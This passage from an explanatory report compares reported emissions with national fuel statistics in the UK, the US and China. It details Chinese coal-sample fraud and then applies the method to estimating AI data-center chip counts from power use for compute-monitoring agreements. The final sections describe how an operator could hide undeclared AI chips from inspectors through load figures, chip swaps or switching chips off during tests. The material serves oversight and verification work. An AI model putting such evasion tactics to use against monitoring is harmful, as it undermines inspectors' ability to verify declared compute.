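The sector figures in the energy balance have their own weaknesses. *Methodology changes to natural gas statistics* (2026) explains that the government collects data on final gas consumption from energy suppliers and then estimates how much each sector used. Ricardo notes that suppliers know the total demand for a fuel much better than its use by industry. According to Clark (2026), in *Methodology changes sector definitions*, a review of the UK statistics found that some sectors were defined differently for different fuels, so a sector's gas and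 oil figures did not necessarily cover the same companies.

Ricardo compares refineries' emissions data with the national energy statistics and uses the results to revise the inventory's figure for "other petroleum gases". Refineries make these gases from crude oil and burn much of them on site without a sale to record, so the statistics are more likely to be wrong. Ricardo also reports its most important doubts to the government's energy statisticians. It finished its analysis of the 2023 reports from onshore sites in May 2024, in time for the statisticians to consider it before publishing the energy balance in July.

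The latest British inventory, *UK Greenhouse Gas Inventory, 1990 to 2024* (Brown, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026), comes with a spreadsheet that reconciles fuel use for 2024. According to *UK greenhouse gas emissions statistics*, the government also corrected its shipping estimates in 2026, scaling them to match fuel sales in the energy statistics because the two had been inconsistent. Agreement between the estimates and the sales figures therefore no longer tests either one, as is also true when monitor readings are scaled to fuel data.

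The same problem affects much of the inventory. For refineries, glass, bricks and several other industries, Ricardo takes data directly from the trading-system reports. Its cement data come from a trade association that bases its figures on the same reports. For petroleum coke and waste solvents burned in industry, Ricardo has no data except these reports. An official who wants to test the reports therefore has to use the original energy statistics and find out whether statisticians have already adjusted those statistics to fit the reports.

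### From a national gap to a single plant

Even an accurate national total can't show which plant misreported its emissions. Suppose the statistics imply that an industry with 50 plants emitted 60 Mt of carbon dioxide, but the plants report 58.5 Mt. The 1.5 Mt gap could arise because one plant left out that amount, because all 50 used a carbon factor that is 2.5 percent too low, or because the statisticians assigned some of another industry's fuel to this one.

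The sector total in the national statistics may also be too uncertain to reveal a missing facility. If it is accurate to ±3 percent, or 1.8 Mt, that uncertainty alone could explain a gap of 1.5 Mt. The average plant in this industry emits only 1.2 Mt, so the comparison could miss an entire unreported plant. A comparison with national electricity figures could miss an unreported data center for the same reason.

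The regulator can narrow the search by splitting the total by fuel, region or year. If the whole gap is in coal, plants that burn only gas are unlikely to be responsible. If the gap is confined to one region or began in one year, the regulator can look for a plant that fits that place or date. But the statistics are usually less reliable for smaller groups.

The regulator eventually has to check records for individual plants. It should do so even if the totals match, because errors at different plants can cancel out, as they did in the comparison of US chimney monitors with fuel records.

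### Harmonizing the US figures

EIA and EPA each publish an official total for U.S. emissions from energy, EIA in its *Monthly Energy Review* and EPA in the national greenhouse gas inventory. A 2021 infrastructure law called for a system to harmonize the two agencies' estimates, and EIA released their joint study on September 25, 2025.

From 2018 to 2022, EIA's total was about 3 percent higher than EPA's each year. For 2022, EIA breaks down the difference by sector, in Mt of carbon dioxide:

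| Sector | EIA | EPA | Difference | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 1,840 | 1,760 | +80 | EIA includes fuel for international ships and aircraft |
| Industry | 960 | 895 | +65 | EPA counts some emissions as industrial processes |
| Electric power | 1,539 | 1,545 | −6 | The agencies have different figures for burning municipal waste |
| Homes | 340 | 334 | +6 | The agencies divide gasoline and diesel differently between sectors |
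| Commercial buildings | 260 | 259 | +1 | EIA has newer fuel data and divides gasoline and diesel differently |
| US territories | Not included | 23 | −23 | EIA covers only the 50 states and Washington, D.C. |
| Total | 4,939 | 4,816 | +123 | |

The total difference between EIA and EPA understates how much they disagree, because some differences cancel. The absolute differences by sector add up to 181 Mt. Differences also cancel within transportation. Fuel for international transport raises EIA's figure by 100 Mt relative to EPA's, but updated data, the division of gasoline and diesel, and assumptions about lubricants together lower it by 20 Mt, leaving a gap of 80 Mt.

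In industry, the largest cause is a difference in definitions. EIA counts all carbon dioxide from coking coal as energy emissions, while EPA follows international reporting rules and counts emissions from the coking coal used to make iron and steel under industrial processes. These and similar cases account for 64 Mt. If a regulator compared steelworks' reports with EPA's energy figures without adding process emissions to those figures, the steelworks would seem to report far too much carbon.

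The agencies also make different assumptions about how much fuel is used as raw material and how much of its carbon stays in products. Aligning these assumptions adds 8 Mt to EIA's figure for industry. The agencies are still studying some of them, and a difference in their totals for municipal waste.

After all the adjustments, the difference between the EPA and EIA totals falls to practically zero. This shows that the agencies can explain why their published totals differ, but it is weak evidence that either total is right, because EPA takes most of its fuel data from EIA and EIA takes its emission factors from EPA. EIA points out that this exchange does not bias either estimate, since the fuel data and the emission factors don't depend on each other. But if EIA's fuel data omit a power station's coal, both totals will usually omit it.

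EPA also uses facility data from its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program for some industrial estimates in the inventory, including the estimate of natural gas used to make ammonia. Comparing an ammonia plant's report with that part of the inventory is therefore not a fully independent check.

Neither agency plans to change its methods because of the study. EIA publishes its totals to accompany its energy data, while EPA's have to be comparable with other countries' inventories. Keeping both sets of totals is reasonable as long as users can convert one to the other. The study gives the adjustments only for 2022, though the agencies say a similar analysis would work for other recent years.

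### China's missing coal

China publishes an energy balance for the whole country and another for each of 30 provinces. The provincial figures should add up to the national ones. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China’s carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated emissions from both sets and found a large difference for 2010:

| | National balance | Sum of provinces | Difference |
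|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 7,693 Mt | 9,084 Mt | 18% |
| Raw coal | 3,163 Mt | 3,910 Mt | 24% |
| Crude oil | 429 Mt | 441 Mt | 3% |
| Natural gas | 94.2 billion m³ | 111.6 billion m³ | 19% |

The gap of 1.39 billion tonnes was about equal to Japan's annual carbon dioxide emissions. Coal accounted for 71 percent of it. The figures for natural gas also differed by a large percentage, but China burned so little gas that it contributed only 2 percent of the gap.

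The gap between China's national and provincial figures was about 1 percent in 1997, rose to 10 percent in 2003, fell to 5 percent a year later and then widened to 18 percent in 2010. China revised its national energy figures in 2005 and 2010, paying special attention to coal, but neither revision dealt with this gap.

The National Bureau of Statistics, which publishes the national balance, attributed the mismatch in energy use to different factors for converting fuel into standard units of energy. Guan and colleagues tested this by comparing the coal figures in tonnes, before conversion. They still found a difference of 747 million tonnes, so conversion factors could not be the main cause.

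Coal washing, which removes rock and other impurities, and manufacturing each accounted for 37 percent of the difference between the two sets of coal statistics. Power generation accounted for only 2 percent. The two sets were therefore much more consistent for power stations, which are mostly large and keep good records, than for coal washing or manufacturing.

Guan and colleagues suggest that small companies were one reason. Small firms produced 31 percent of China's coal in 2009, and most had no energy records or no staff qualified to report them. The government had ordered many small mines and washing plants to close, but many had reopened or moved. The provinces also recorded using 522 million tonnes more raw coal in 2009 than was available to them, including imports, a statistical difference of 17 percent of supply. Mines missing from the official figures may explain much of this difference.

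Politics may also have distorted the figures. Local officials' careers depended on economic growth, which gave them a reason to exaggerate output and then report enough energy use to match. The provinces' combined economic output was 9 percent above the national figure. Guan and colleagues think the national government's energy efficiency target led it to underreport coal use unintentionally. The provincial figures could therefore be too high and the national ones too low.

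Comparing the two totals could not show how much each contributed to the gap. A later economic census, covering 2013, provided better evidence by finding coal use that the regular surveys had missed, much of it at small companies. In 2015 the National Bureau of Statistics raised its coal figures for earlier years. The 2012 figure rose by about 600 million tonnes, or 17 percent, bringing it closer to the provincial total. A later paper co-authored by Guan put China's energy use from 2000 to 2012 at 10 percent above the national statistics, according to ENN's *China's carbon emissions may be lower than estimated*. The paper also disputed the carbon content of Chinese coal, which is a separate question from how much coal China burned.

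A regulator that relies on the first published figure can reject accurate reports and accept incomplete ones. If every coal user in China had reported accurately for 2012, their total would have been 17 percent above the national statistics published before the revision, whereas reports that left out a seventh of the coal would have matched those statistics.

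## Why fuel quantities cannot test reported carbon content

When China raised its coal figures in 2015, it corrected the number of tonnes burned. Emissions also depend on how much carbon each tonne contains, which a scale can't measure. A plant can therefore report every tonne it bought and still understate its emissions. In 2021 and 2022, China's environment ministry found companies helping power plants do this with altered laboratory reports and fake coal samples.

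### The right tonnage with the wrong carbon content

An imaginary Chinese power station burns 1,000,000 tonnes of coal in 2021. The coal is 56 percent carbon by weight, and 99 percent of the carbon burns, the fraction that Chinese rules assume for all coal. The factor 44/12 converts carbon to carbon dioxide:

1,000,000 t × 0.56 × 0.99 × 44/12 = 2.03 Mt

Suppose the plant reports a carbon content of 50.4 percent, which is 10 percent below the true value. Its reported emissions fall by 10 percent, to 1.83 Mt. The supplier's invoices, the stock surveys and the scale at the boilers still show 1,000,000 tonnes of fuel, so a fuel reconciliation would show no gap, although 203,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide are missing from the report. More accurate scales or totals over several years wouldn't reveal the error.

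An error in the heating value may or may not matter. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *企业温室气体排放核算方法与报告指南 发电设施*, the rules for power plants that applied in 2021, state carbon content per gigajoule. A plant that has measured its carbon gets this figure by dividing the carbon in a tonne by the heating value:

emissions = tonnes × heating value × (carbon per tonne ÷ heating value) × 0.99 × 44/12

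The heating value cancels out, so misstating it doesn't change reported emissions. But if the plant uses a standard figure for carbon per gigajoule, the heating value doesn't cancel, and understating it by 10 percent lowers reported emissions by 10 percent.

Moisture can have the same effect, because somebody has to convert the laboratory's result for dried coal to the wet coal that the plant weighed:

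carbon in wet coal = carbon in tested coal × (100 − % moisture when weighed) ÷ (100 − % moisture when tested)

If coal tests at 61.1 percent carbon with 4 percent water, the same coal is 56 percent carbon when weighed with 12 percent water. A plant that falsely claimed 20 percent water would get 50.9 percent carbon, which lowers its reported emissions by 9 percent without changing the laboratory's carbon reading. An honest plant can also report the wrong emissions if its coal gets wet between sampling and weighing. Rain that raises the moisture from 12 to 15 percent turns 1,000,000 tonnes of coal into 1,035,000 tonnes with no extra carbon, so the plant should sample its coal where it weighs it.

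### From the conveyor to the laboratory

The imaginary station burns about 83,000 tonnes of coal a month, and the laboratory burns a gram or less to measure its carbon. Under the 2021 rules, a plant without daily carbon tests could get from one to the other like this:

1. Each day, workers or a machine take small amounts of coal from the flow to the boilers.
2. Workers crush, mix and divide this coal until they have a small portion that represents the day.
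3. At the end of the month, they mix the daily portions into one sample.
4. The laboratory burns a weighed amount in oxygen and works out the carbon from the carbon dioxide it produces. It burns another portion in a calorimeter to find the heating value.
5. The laboratory or the plant converts the results to the moisture of the coal as weighed.

The laboratory had 30 days to test each month's sample. If an accredited laboratory already tested each delivery, plants could also use those results, weighted by tonnage. Plants had to keep the samples for at least a year and the records for five.

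Errors can enter at every step. If the daily portions are all the same size but the plant burns twice as much coal on some days as on others, the mixture gives too little weight to the busy days. Random sampling errors average out over many samples, but deliberate substitution doesn't, and even perfect laboratory work can't correct for it because the laboratory tests only the coal it receives.

### Official defaults and typical coal

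A plant that doesn't measure the carbon content of its fuel has to use an official default. China's 2021 default for every type of coal was 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, or 123 kg of carbon dioxide, well above the EU defaults for both coking coal and lignite. *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China* (2018) gives a typical Chinese figure, based on sampling, of 0.02659 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, so the default was 26 percent higher. The default heating value was also high, at 26.7 GJ per tonne compared with an average of 20.95. A plant that used both defaults would report about 60 percent more carbon dioxide per tonne of coal than one that burned average coal and measured it.

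International default emission factors can also fit Chinese coal badly. For *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China* (2015), Liu, Guan and colleagues analyzed 602 coal samples from 100 mining areas and found emission factors that were on average 40 percent below the IPCC defaults. They also raised the estimate of China's energy use, but their estimate of its 2013 emissions from fossil fuels and cement was still 14 percent below other prominent inventories.

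Chinese coal has less carbon per tonne mainly because it has less energy per tonne, so the 40 percent figure does not mean that it releases 40 percent less carbon dioxide for the same heat. The 2018 paper gives Chinese coal a heating value 28 percent below the United Nations' global average of 29.3 GJ per tonne, but a carbon content per gigajoule about 3 percent above the IPCC default. An inventory that starts from the energy burned therefore needs a smaller correction than one that multiplies tonnes by an international default.

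Later inventories have kept values close to these. *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019-2025* (2026) uses 21 GJ per tonne and 0.02632 tonnes of carbon per GJ for raw coal. These averages suit a national total better than a single plant, which may burn washed, blended or imported coal. They can also become outdated because power plants burn more low-quality coal when supplies are short.

### Why a high default invites false measurements

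A default close to the average would make the total too low. Suppose half of all plants burn coal with 5 percent more carbon than average and half burn coal with 5 percent less. The plants with low-carbon coal would measure it, the others would use the default, and their combined reported emissions would be about 2.5 percent too low. A default above the carbon content of any ordinary coal avoids this, because nearly every plant would report lower emissions by measuring. China's rules also barred plants that had started measuring from going back to the default in later years, though the default still applied to any month without a valid test.

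The higher the default, the more a plant can gain from a false measurement. In China's trading system, a plant receives free allowances according to the electricity and heat it supplies. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *2021、2022年度全国碳排放权交易配额总量设定与分配实施方案（发电行业）*, the allocation plan for 2021 and 2022, gave smaller conventional coal units 0.8773 tonnes per megawatt-hour for 2021, before adjustments for cooling, load and heat supply. If the imaginary station supplied 2.33 million megawatt-hours and needed no adjustment, it would receive 2.05 million allowances:

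| How the plant determines carbon | Reported emissions | Allowances left over or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Default carbon content, measured heating value | 2.56 Mt | 511,000 missing |
| Accurate measurement | 2.03 Mt | 14,000 left over |
| Measurement 10% too low | 1.83 Mt | 217,000 left over |

All three reports list the same million tonnes of coal. If the plant had no valid carbon test for one month, the default would raise its reported annual emissions by about 44,000 tonnes, so the plant would have a strong reason to pass off other coal as the missing sample.

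The first trading period ran from July to December 2021 but covered emissions from 2019 and 2020. Plants had already burned their coal from those years, so those that had kept none of it had nothing left to sample.

### The Chinese coal-sample cases

In July 2021, reports emerged that Zhongtan Nengtou, a Beijing consultancy, had falsified emissions data for power companies. According to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*, the environment ministry responded by looking more closely at data quality. It sent 31 inspection teams from October to December and published its findings on March 14, 2022.

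S&P Global (2022) describes those findings in detail. Zhongtan Nengtou had altered test reports for companies including Inner Mongolia Erdos High-tech Materials. It knew that some plants had not kept their monthly samples from 2019 and 2020 and advised them to prepare fake ones. In its contracts, the company promised clients that it could turn a shortage of allowances into a profit.

The Liaoning Dongmei Testing and Analysis Research Institute issued monthly carbon reports for plants that had sent in their samples all at once. It changed the sampling and testing dates to make the reports look like regular monthly tests. The ministry also named two companies that checked emissions reports, SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo. SinoCarbon overlooked falsified tests, and the employees who signed its reports had not done the work. SinoCarbon blamed pandemic restrictions and said companies had given it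 falsified documents. Qingdao Xinuo claimed to have checked original coal test records that did not exist.

The gains could be large. China Policy's *cracking down on carbon cowboys* describes an Inner Mongolian power plant whose emissions fell by about 2 million tonnes on paper. That reduction, about as much as the imaginary station emits in a year, was worth 100 million yuan in allowances. At the same price, 50 yuan a tonne, using the default would have cost the imaginary station about 26 million yuan. But some companies got favorable figures without fraud, by using legal loopholes in the rules on coal data, according to Zhang Xiliang, who led the expert committee that designed the market.

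### How inspectors found the false reports

The evidence came mostly from documents and samples. Hou (2022), in *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*, explains that reports for several months referred to coal that had reached the laboratory together. Some plants had several sets of test reports and production data with different values. Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data* reports that the inspectors also took and tested coal samples and checked the reported data. But they could sample only the coal on site in late 2021, so evidence about 2019 and 2020 had to come mainly from old records.

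None of these accounts describes fraud being found by comparing fuel purchases with reported fuel use. Such a comparison could have exposed some of the fraud, because Zhongtan Nengtou's reports also contained false figures for the amount of coal burned, but it would have missed the false carbon contents. Invoices were a fairly good check on tonnage alone. Under the 2021 rules, plants had to prefer production records, usually from scales at the boilers, and use suppliers' bills only as a last resort, so a bill could provide a separate measurement of the coal's weight.

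### Changes to testing and data submission

From April 2022, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment required plants to get a carbon test report from an accredited laboratory within 40 days of the end of each month. Plants had previously been allowed to test carbon in their own laboratories. The ministry's explanation of the changes, *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读* (2022), says the report must also give the sample's heating value, hydrogen, sulfur and moisture so that officials can cross-check the figures. Plants had to upload the report and stamped records of their fuel use and output by the same deadline. This makes it harder to invent a year of monthly tests after the year has ended.

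The cross-check works because carbon content per gigajoule varies little between coals. The imaginary station's coal contains 0.0267 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule. If a forger lowers the carbon figure by 10 percent and leaves the heating value at 21 GJ per tonne, carbon per gigajoule falls to 0.0240 tonnes, below the EU defaults for both coking coal and lignite. To hide the change, the forger would have to alter the heating value and hydrogen figures as well, or send the laboratory a sample of coal that contains less carbon.

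In June 2022 the ministry lowered the default carbon content by about 8 percent, to 0.03085 tonnes per gigajoule. Using the new default would add about 319,000 tonnes to the imaginary station's reported emissions, down from about 525,000. The default still encourages plants to measure, but they have less to gain by faking a test. More detailed guidelines took effect in 2023, with methods for verifying coal quantities, carbon contents and heating values, as Xue reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

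In Chongqing, a municipality in southwestern China, the 32 local power companies in the national carbon market each check their own monthly data, then a district office reviews the paperwork and a city agency reviews the technical details. In 2024 the city reviewers found 286 problems and sent submissions back 203 times, according to the Chongqing Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*. Most of the problems were missing documents or documents that didn't support the reported figures. Two companies had their submissions rejected 14 times each.

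January and February accounted for 75 of these problems, according to the Chongqing Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于2024年1—2月纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*. The rate then fell from about 38 a month to 21 for the rest of the year. District offices found more problems over the same period, so part of the fall may be because they caught errors first. The combined monthly rate for both levels of review still fell by about a quarter. This suggests the paperwork improved, but it doesn't show whether the coal samples were genuine.

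Chongqing also had a government laboratory retest coal in 2025. The Chongqing Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于开展2025年全国碳市场重点排放单位煤质分析比对工作的通知* (2025) called for two comparisons a year at each power company and three at each cement company. The laboratory measured carbon, hydrogen, heating value, moisture and several other properties, and compared the results with the plant's own test report. This can expose an altered report or a careless laboratory. But plants could mail in the coal themselves, and power companies that did so knew in advance that the samples would be from October and November. A plant that had sent substitute coal to its usual laboratory could send some of the same coal to the government laboratory.

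Better testing matters more as the carbon market grows. According to IEEFA, an energy research institute, the market now covers about 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, including some from industries outside the power sector, and the government plans to start moving to an absolute cap by 2027.

### Records that can test coal quality

Which record exposes a false carbon content depends on how the plant produced it. Suppose the imaginary station either changes the carbon figure on a genuine report or sends the laboratory poorer coal with 10 percent less carbon and 10 percent less energy per tonne:

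| Record | Altered carbon figure | Substituted coal |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes on the supplier's invoice | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Carbon per gigajoule on the test report | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Retest of the stored sample | Exposed | Exposed only if the plant stored the real coal |
| Supplier's test of the heating value | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Electricity per tonne of coal | Not exposed | Exposed |
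| Chimney monitor | Exposed if accurate enough | Exposed if accurate enough |

A supplier's test is useful because coal prices often depend on heating value, so the buyer and seller have opposing interests in the result, as they do in the coal's weight. If the supplier measured 21 GJ per tonne and the plant's sample contains only 18.9, the regulator can ask why the plant paid for better coal than it says it burned. This comparison is harder when a plant blends coal from many mines.

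Electricity output provides another check on the heating value. The station supplied 8.4 million GJ of electricity from 21 million GJ of coal, an efficiency of 40 percent. If the coal had contained only 18.9 GJ per tonne, the efficiency would have been 44 percent, which would be surprising for an older, smaller unit. A forger who lowers both the carbon and the heating value passes the test of carbon per gigajoule but has to explain the high efficiency. Accurate fuel quantities do help with this check, because calculating the efficiency requires the correct tonnage.

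A regulator should be careful about using official averages for this comparison. The Chinese government uses measurements reported by plants in the trading system to calculate national emission factors for electricity. The ministry also used plants' verified 2021 emissions to set that year's allowance benchmarks. If many plants understated their carbon, these averages would also be too low, and the false reports would look normal.

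A regulator can check an old test by retesting the stored sample, but China's 2021 rules required plants to keep samples for only one year. Samples are better evidence if someone other than the plant holds a sealed portion. An inspector who arrives unannounced can take coal from the conveyor instead of relying on the plant's sample, though this tests only the coal burned that day.

A chimney monitor doesn't depend on a coal sample. A monitor with an uncertainty of 5 percent would reveal the station's missing 0.20 Mt, but one with the larger error that Quick estimated for monitors at US coal plants would not.

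## Converting electricity use into an estimate of AI computing capacity

Estimating a data center's computing capacity from its electricity use is like estimating emissions from coal of unknown carbon content, but with several uncertain factors instead of one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, and five of them include monitoring power consumption to find hidden facilities. An inspector could also use power data to test what an operator declares about a known site. The counterpart of the emissions equation is:

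average facility power = number of chips × server power per chip × average load × PUE + other equipment

Server power per chip is the maximum power of a server divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes a share of the power used by the server's memory, fans and ordinary processors. Average load is the average power the servers draw, as a fraction of that maximum. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and electrical losses add 20 percent to the computing equipment's energy use. Other equipment includes storage, network switches and ordinary servers, along with their cooling. Multiplying the average power by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the annual electricity use. An inspector with a meter reading can estimate the number of chips by solving the equation for it.

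The emissions equation works because completely burning a given amount of carbon always produces the same amount of carbon dioxide. No physical law similarly fixes the amount of computing done per megawatt-hour, which changes with each generation of chips. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led study (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), notes that nearly all the electricity used by computing equipment ends up as heat. A megawatt-hour produces the same heat whether the chips trained a model or sat idle.

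### What each factor is worth and who knows it

The best recent figures for US data centers come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center. Its researchers Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate most of the factors in the equation:

| Factor | Recent figures | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per chip | 1.275 kW at most for Nvidia's H100 | The manufacturer publishes the maximum, and the operator can measure actual use |
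| Average load | About 72% for training and 33% for inference, calculated below | Operator |
| PUE | 1.145 on average for US facilities with AI equipment; 1.18 to 1.42 across eight US grid regions | Operator |
| Other equipment | Networking used 4.5% of US data center electricity in 2024 | Operator |

Server power is the easiest factor to find. The H100 and its close relative the H200 dominated 2024 US shipments of graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. A server with eight H100s has a maximum rating of about 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Manufacturers generally calculate such ratings by adding up every component's power limit, so a working server usually draws less. Guidi and colleagues put the highest measured power at 85 percent of the rating in a calculation for conventional servers.

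Load is much less certain, because it depends on how busy the servers are and how much power they draw when they have nothing to do:

average load = share of time busy × power when busy + share of time idle × power when idle

Smith and colleagues assume that servers used for training, which means building a model from data, are busy 80 percent of the time. They expect servers used for inference, which means running a finished model for users, to be busy only 20 percent of the time by 2030, because operators install enough of them to handle the busiest hours. Idle servers draw 20 percent of their maximum rated power. If busy servers draw 85 percent, average power draw is 72 percent of the maximum for training and 33 percent for inference, so a training chip uses more than twice as much electricity as an identical chip used for inference.

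The evidence for these figures is thin. The 20 percent idle figure comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chip company supported it. But some industry experts told the Berkeley Lab team that idle servers in commercial use might draw as much as 50 percent of their maximum power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. The estimates of how busy the servers are come mainly from conversations with experts, and the lab's previous report put the busy time of inference servers at 40 percent. If inference servers were busy 30 percent of the time and drew 30 percent of their maximum power when idle, their average load would be 47 percent instead of 33 percent.

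PUE varies less. Facilities with AI equipment average 1.145, well below the 1.45 average for all US data centers in 2024, partly because liquid cooling for AI servers uses less energy. The regional figures in the table vary with climate, from 1.18 on the cool Pacific coast to 1.42 in hot, humid parts of Texas. Both sets of figures come from models, so a particular building's PUE may fall outside them.

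Apart from the manufacturer's rating, the operator holds nearly all this information. This weakens the check, because an operator with undeclared chips can supply a load figure that accounts for the electricity those chips use. For example, a site with 60,000 chips at 67 percent load draws about as much power as one with 50,000 at 80 percent.

### A site with 50,000 H100s

Suppose an operator declares 50,000 H100s that it uses for training, with an average load of 80 percent, a PUE of 1.2 and no other equipment:

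| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum server power | 50,000 × 1.275 kW | 63.75 MW |
| Average IT load | 63.75 MW × 0.80 | 51.0 MW |
| Average facility power | 51.0 MW × 1.2 | 61.2 MW |
| Electricity per year | 61.2 MW × 8,760 hours | 536 GWh |

The IT load is the power used by the computing equipment alone. Suppose the uncertainties, at 95 percent confidence, are 5 percent for server power, 15 percent for load and 8 percent for PUE. Percentage uncertainties in factors that multiply together combine in the same way as in the tolerance formula for coal:

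√(5² + 15² + 8²) = 17.7 percent

The tolerance is therefore about 8,900 chips, and the site could have almost 59,000 without failing the check. In the first coal example, the tolerance was only about 5 percent of emissions. A better electricity meter would hardly help, because a meter accurate to 1 percent already adds almost nothing to the total uncertainty.

If a separate meter measures the IT load, the inspector no longer has to estimate the PUE. This helps less than one might expect, because most of the uncertainty comes from the load:

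| What the inspector knows | Tolerance | Chips within it |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power only | 17.7% | 8,900 |
| IT load from a separate meter | 15.8% | 7,900 |
| Facility power, and average load to within 5% | 10.7% | 5,300 |
| IT load from a separate meter, and average load to within 5% | 7.1% | 3,500 |

An inspector who has to choose between a second meter and evidence of how hard the servers worked should therefore ask for the evidence first. The servers' logs can provide it, but the operator controls those logs. An inspector could instead watch the operator run all the declared chips on an agreed task and measure the power they draw. This would give a reliable figure for power per chip, though an operator with hidden chips could switch them off during the test.

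The 15 percent uncertainty also applies only if the inspector knows what the chips are used for. If the site ran inference at 33 percent load, 61.2 MW would be enough for about 121,000 H100s. An operator could hide more chips by misstating their use than by exploiting all the other uncertainties combined. The site's average of 1.02 kW per chip is also high for a typical server. Smith and colleagues estimate that all US servers with eight GPUs, including older ones, average just over 4 kW in 2026, or about 0.5 kW per chip.

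### The same sum with a newer chip

Nvidia's B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which came after the H100 and H200. It has about 2.25 times the H100's computing performance, and a server with eight of them has a maximum rating of about 14.3 kW, or 1.79 kW per chip. With the same load, PUE and uncertainties, the results for 50,000 chips are:

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average facility power | 61.2 MW | 85.9 MW |
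| Electricity per year | 536 GWh | 753 GWh |
| Chips within the tolerance | 8,900 | 8,900 |
| H100-equivalents within the tolerance | 8,900 | 19,900 |

The number of H100-equivalents in a set of AI chips is the number of H100s that would have the same computing performance. At the same percentage tolerance, more than twice as much computing capacity could go unnoticed with one chip as with the other.

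An operator could also replace its H100s with B200s without changing its electricity use. The original 61.2 MW would run about 35,600 B200s, which have the computing performance of 80,000 H100s. The site would then have 60 percent more computing capacity than it declared, with fewer chips. An inspector therefore has to know the chip model as well as the power. Emissions per gigajoule of coal vary far less than computing performance per megawatt.

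Rules of thumb become outdated for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions used here, 10 MW would run 8,200 H100s, or enough B200s to match 13,100 H100s. Either figure is accurate enough to estimate a site's scale, but not to test its declared capacity.

A chip's electricity use may track its silicon area more closely than its computing capacity. According to Smith and colleagues, the market research firm IDC forecasts shipments of future high-end GPUs as an equivalent number of Nvidia B300s, adjusted for the number and size of the pieces of silicon in each chip. This unit works well for forecasting electricity use because power rises with silicon area, but it would work poorly for setting a limit on computing capacity because a later chip may do more computing with the same area.

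### Idle chips, other servers and the weather

A chip in a warehouse uses no electricity, so a power meter can't reveal it. A chip that is installed but idle is almost as hard to notice. At 20 percent of maximum power and a PUE of 1.2, an idle H100 adds about 0.31 kW to the facility's load. The tolerance for the original site is 10.8 MW, which could hide about 35,000 idle chips. If the operator put them to work, they would add about another 43 MW and the site would fail the check.

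Ordinary cloud servers in the same building cause the opposite error, an overestimate of the number of AI chips. If they and their cooling use 4.8 MW, an inspector who doesn't know about them will overestimate by about 3,900 H100s. Subtracting their electricity solves this only if somebody has measured it accurately. Suppose a campus averages 200 MW, the AI servers and their cooling draw 61.2 MW of that, and the other 138.8 MW is uncertain by 5 percent. That uncertainty is 6.9 MW, or 11 percent of the power for AI, and it raises the tolerance from 17.7 to 21 percent, or about 10,500 chips. Subtracting the carbon in the steelworks' products caused the same problem. A separate meter for each computer hall would help, as long as an inspector checks that halls described as cloud computing don't contain AI chips.

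Weather affects the comparison from month to month. If the original site's PUE rises from 1.15 in January to 1.25 in July, its power rises by 5.1 MW even though its servers do the same work. An inspector who assumed a constant PUE would wrongly infer an increase of about 4,200 chips. Comparing July with the previous July removes much of this effect, and an IT meter removes nearly all of it.

### Installed chips and work done

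Limits on declared compute, meaning the AI chips and data-center capacity that an operator or state reports, usually apply to what is installed. Annual electricity use depends on both the number of chips and how hard they worked, so it can't establish how many chips there are without evidence about load. An inspector can avoid assuming a load by checking the site's peak power draw. The 50,000 H100s and their cooling can draw at most 76.5 MW at a PUE of 1.2. Allowing for uncertainty in server power and PUE, a sustained reading above about 84 MW would mean that the site was also running other equipment. The test is strong but coarse, because at 80 percent load the site could run about 68,000 chips without exceeding that level.

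Power records are better for checking whether the chips were used at all. If the operator says it has stopped using the 50,000 chips but left them switched on, the site should draw about 15 MW. Even if idle chips drew half their maximum power, the site would draw only 38 MW. A meter reading that stayed at 61 MW would therefore be inconsistent with the operator's claim, although the inspector could not tell from it what the chips were doing.

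Estimating how much computing the site did also requires knowing how close its chips came to their maximum rate, which they rarely reach. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If the site's chips averaged 40 percent of that rate, they would do about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. With poorly written software they might average 20 percent and do half as much, but their electricity use would not necessarily halve, since chips also draw power while they wait for data. An inspector could therefore use the meter to estimate the most work the site could have done, but would need server records to estimate how much it actually did.

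### Berkeley Lab's estimate from shipments

The Berkeley Lab study applies much the same equation to the whole United States. It starts from market research firms' figures for the servers and AI chips shipped each year. For each type of server, the calculation has two main steps:

installed servers = last year's installed servers + shipments − retirements

electricity = installed servers × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

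The model also includes storage and networking equipment. Its estimate for 2024 is 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or thousand GWh), 4.7 percent of US electricity consumption. Its main projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

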